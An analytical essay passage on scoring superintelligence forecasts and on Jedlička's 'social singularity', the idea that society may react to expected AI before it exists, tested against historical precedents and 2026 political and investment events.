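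Government restrictions make forecasts of superintelligence harder to score. If governments halt AI development in 2027 because they fear superintelligence, a forecast that it will arrive in 2028 will score badly even if it was right about the technology. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, one assuming governments restrict the largest training runs and one assuming they don't. Only one of those scenarios will occur, but a sceptic couldn't count a successful ban as proof that there had been nothing to fear.

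### A singularity in society

Jedlička goes further and argues that the expectation of a technological singularity could disrupt society before a machine capable of causing one exists, or even if none is ever built. In this "social singularity", society would act as if the technological one were near or certain, and the reaction would be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Ordinary protest or a delayed regulation wouldn't qualify. The reaction could stop the technology, speed it up or fail to change the outcome, and it might differ between the United States, China and Europe.

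He developed the idea as a criticism of scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI and put up little resistance. He thinks history makes such weak resistance unlikely, and cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of a similar conflict over AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI in 2023. He imagines a future struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or freedom to it.

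A social singularity has to be caused by a machine that people only expect, so the Luddites are an awkward precedent for his central claim. They were reacting to machines that were already cutting their wages. The writers, too, were bargaining over tools that studios could use at once.

Many events of 2026 have the same problem. OpenAI's September pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra changed the course of development slightly, but both were reactions to existing systems, as was much of the opposition to data centres.

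Events like the AI employees' letter, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the bill from Sanders and Casar were more clearly anticipatory. They have changed public discussion but have not yet affected what companies are allowed to do.

Investment provides a stronger case, and it points towards faster development. Investors who expect superintelligence pay for the data centres that might make it possible, and SpaceX's share sale relied partly on that expectation. But Anthropic, for example, also earns tens of billions of dollars from products people already use, so nobody can tell how much of its valuation depends on expectations of superintelligence. Investment has also been rising for years, so it is a poor example of a sudden break.

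On this evidence, a social singularity had not happened by November 2026, though the expectation of superintelligence was affecting politics and investment. Jedlička might reasonably answer that such breaks, like revolutions, often surprise even the people who cause them. He admits that their timing is very hard to predict, and he doesn't say how large a change would count. One reader could therefore date the social singularity to the first big AI investments, while another could deny that it had begun even after a national ban. A workable test would be whether a binding law or treaty, passed mainly because of what later models might do, stops a company from training a model it would otherwise have trained. Sanders's bill would meet that test if Congress passed it and the government enforced it.
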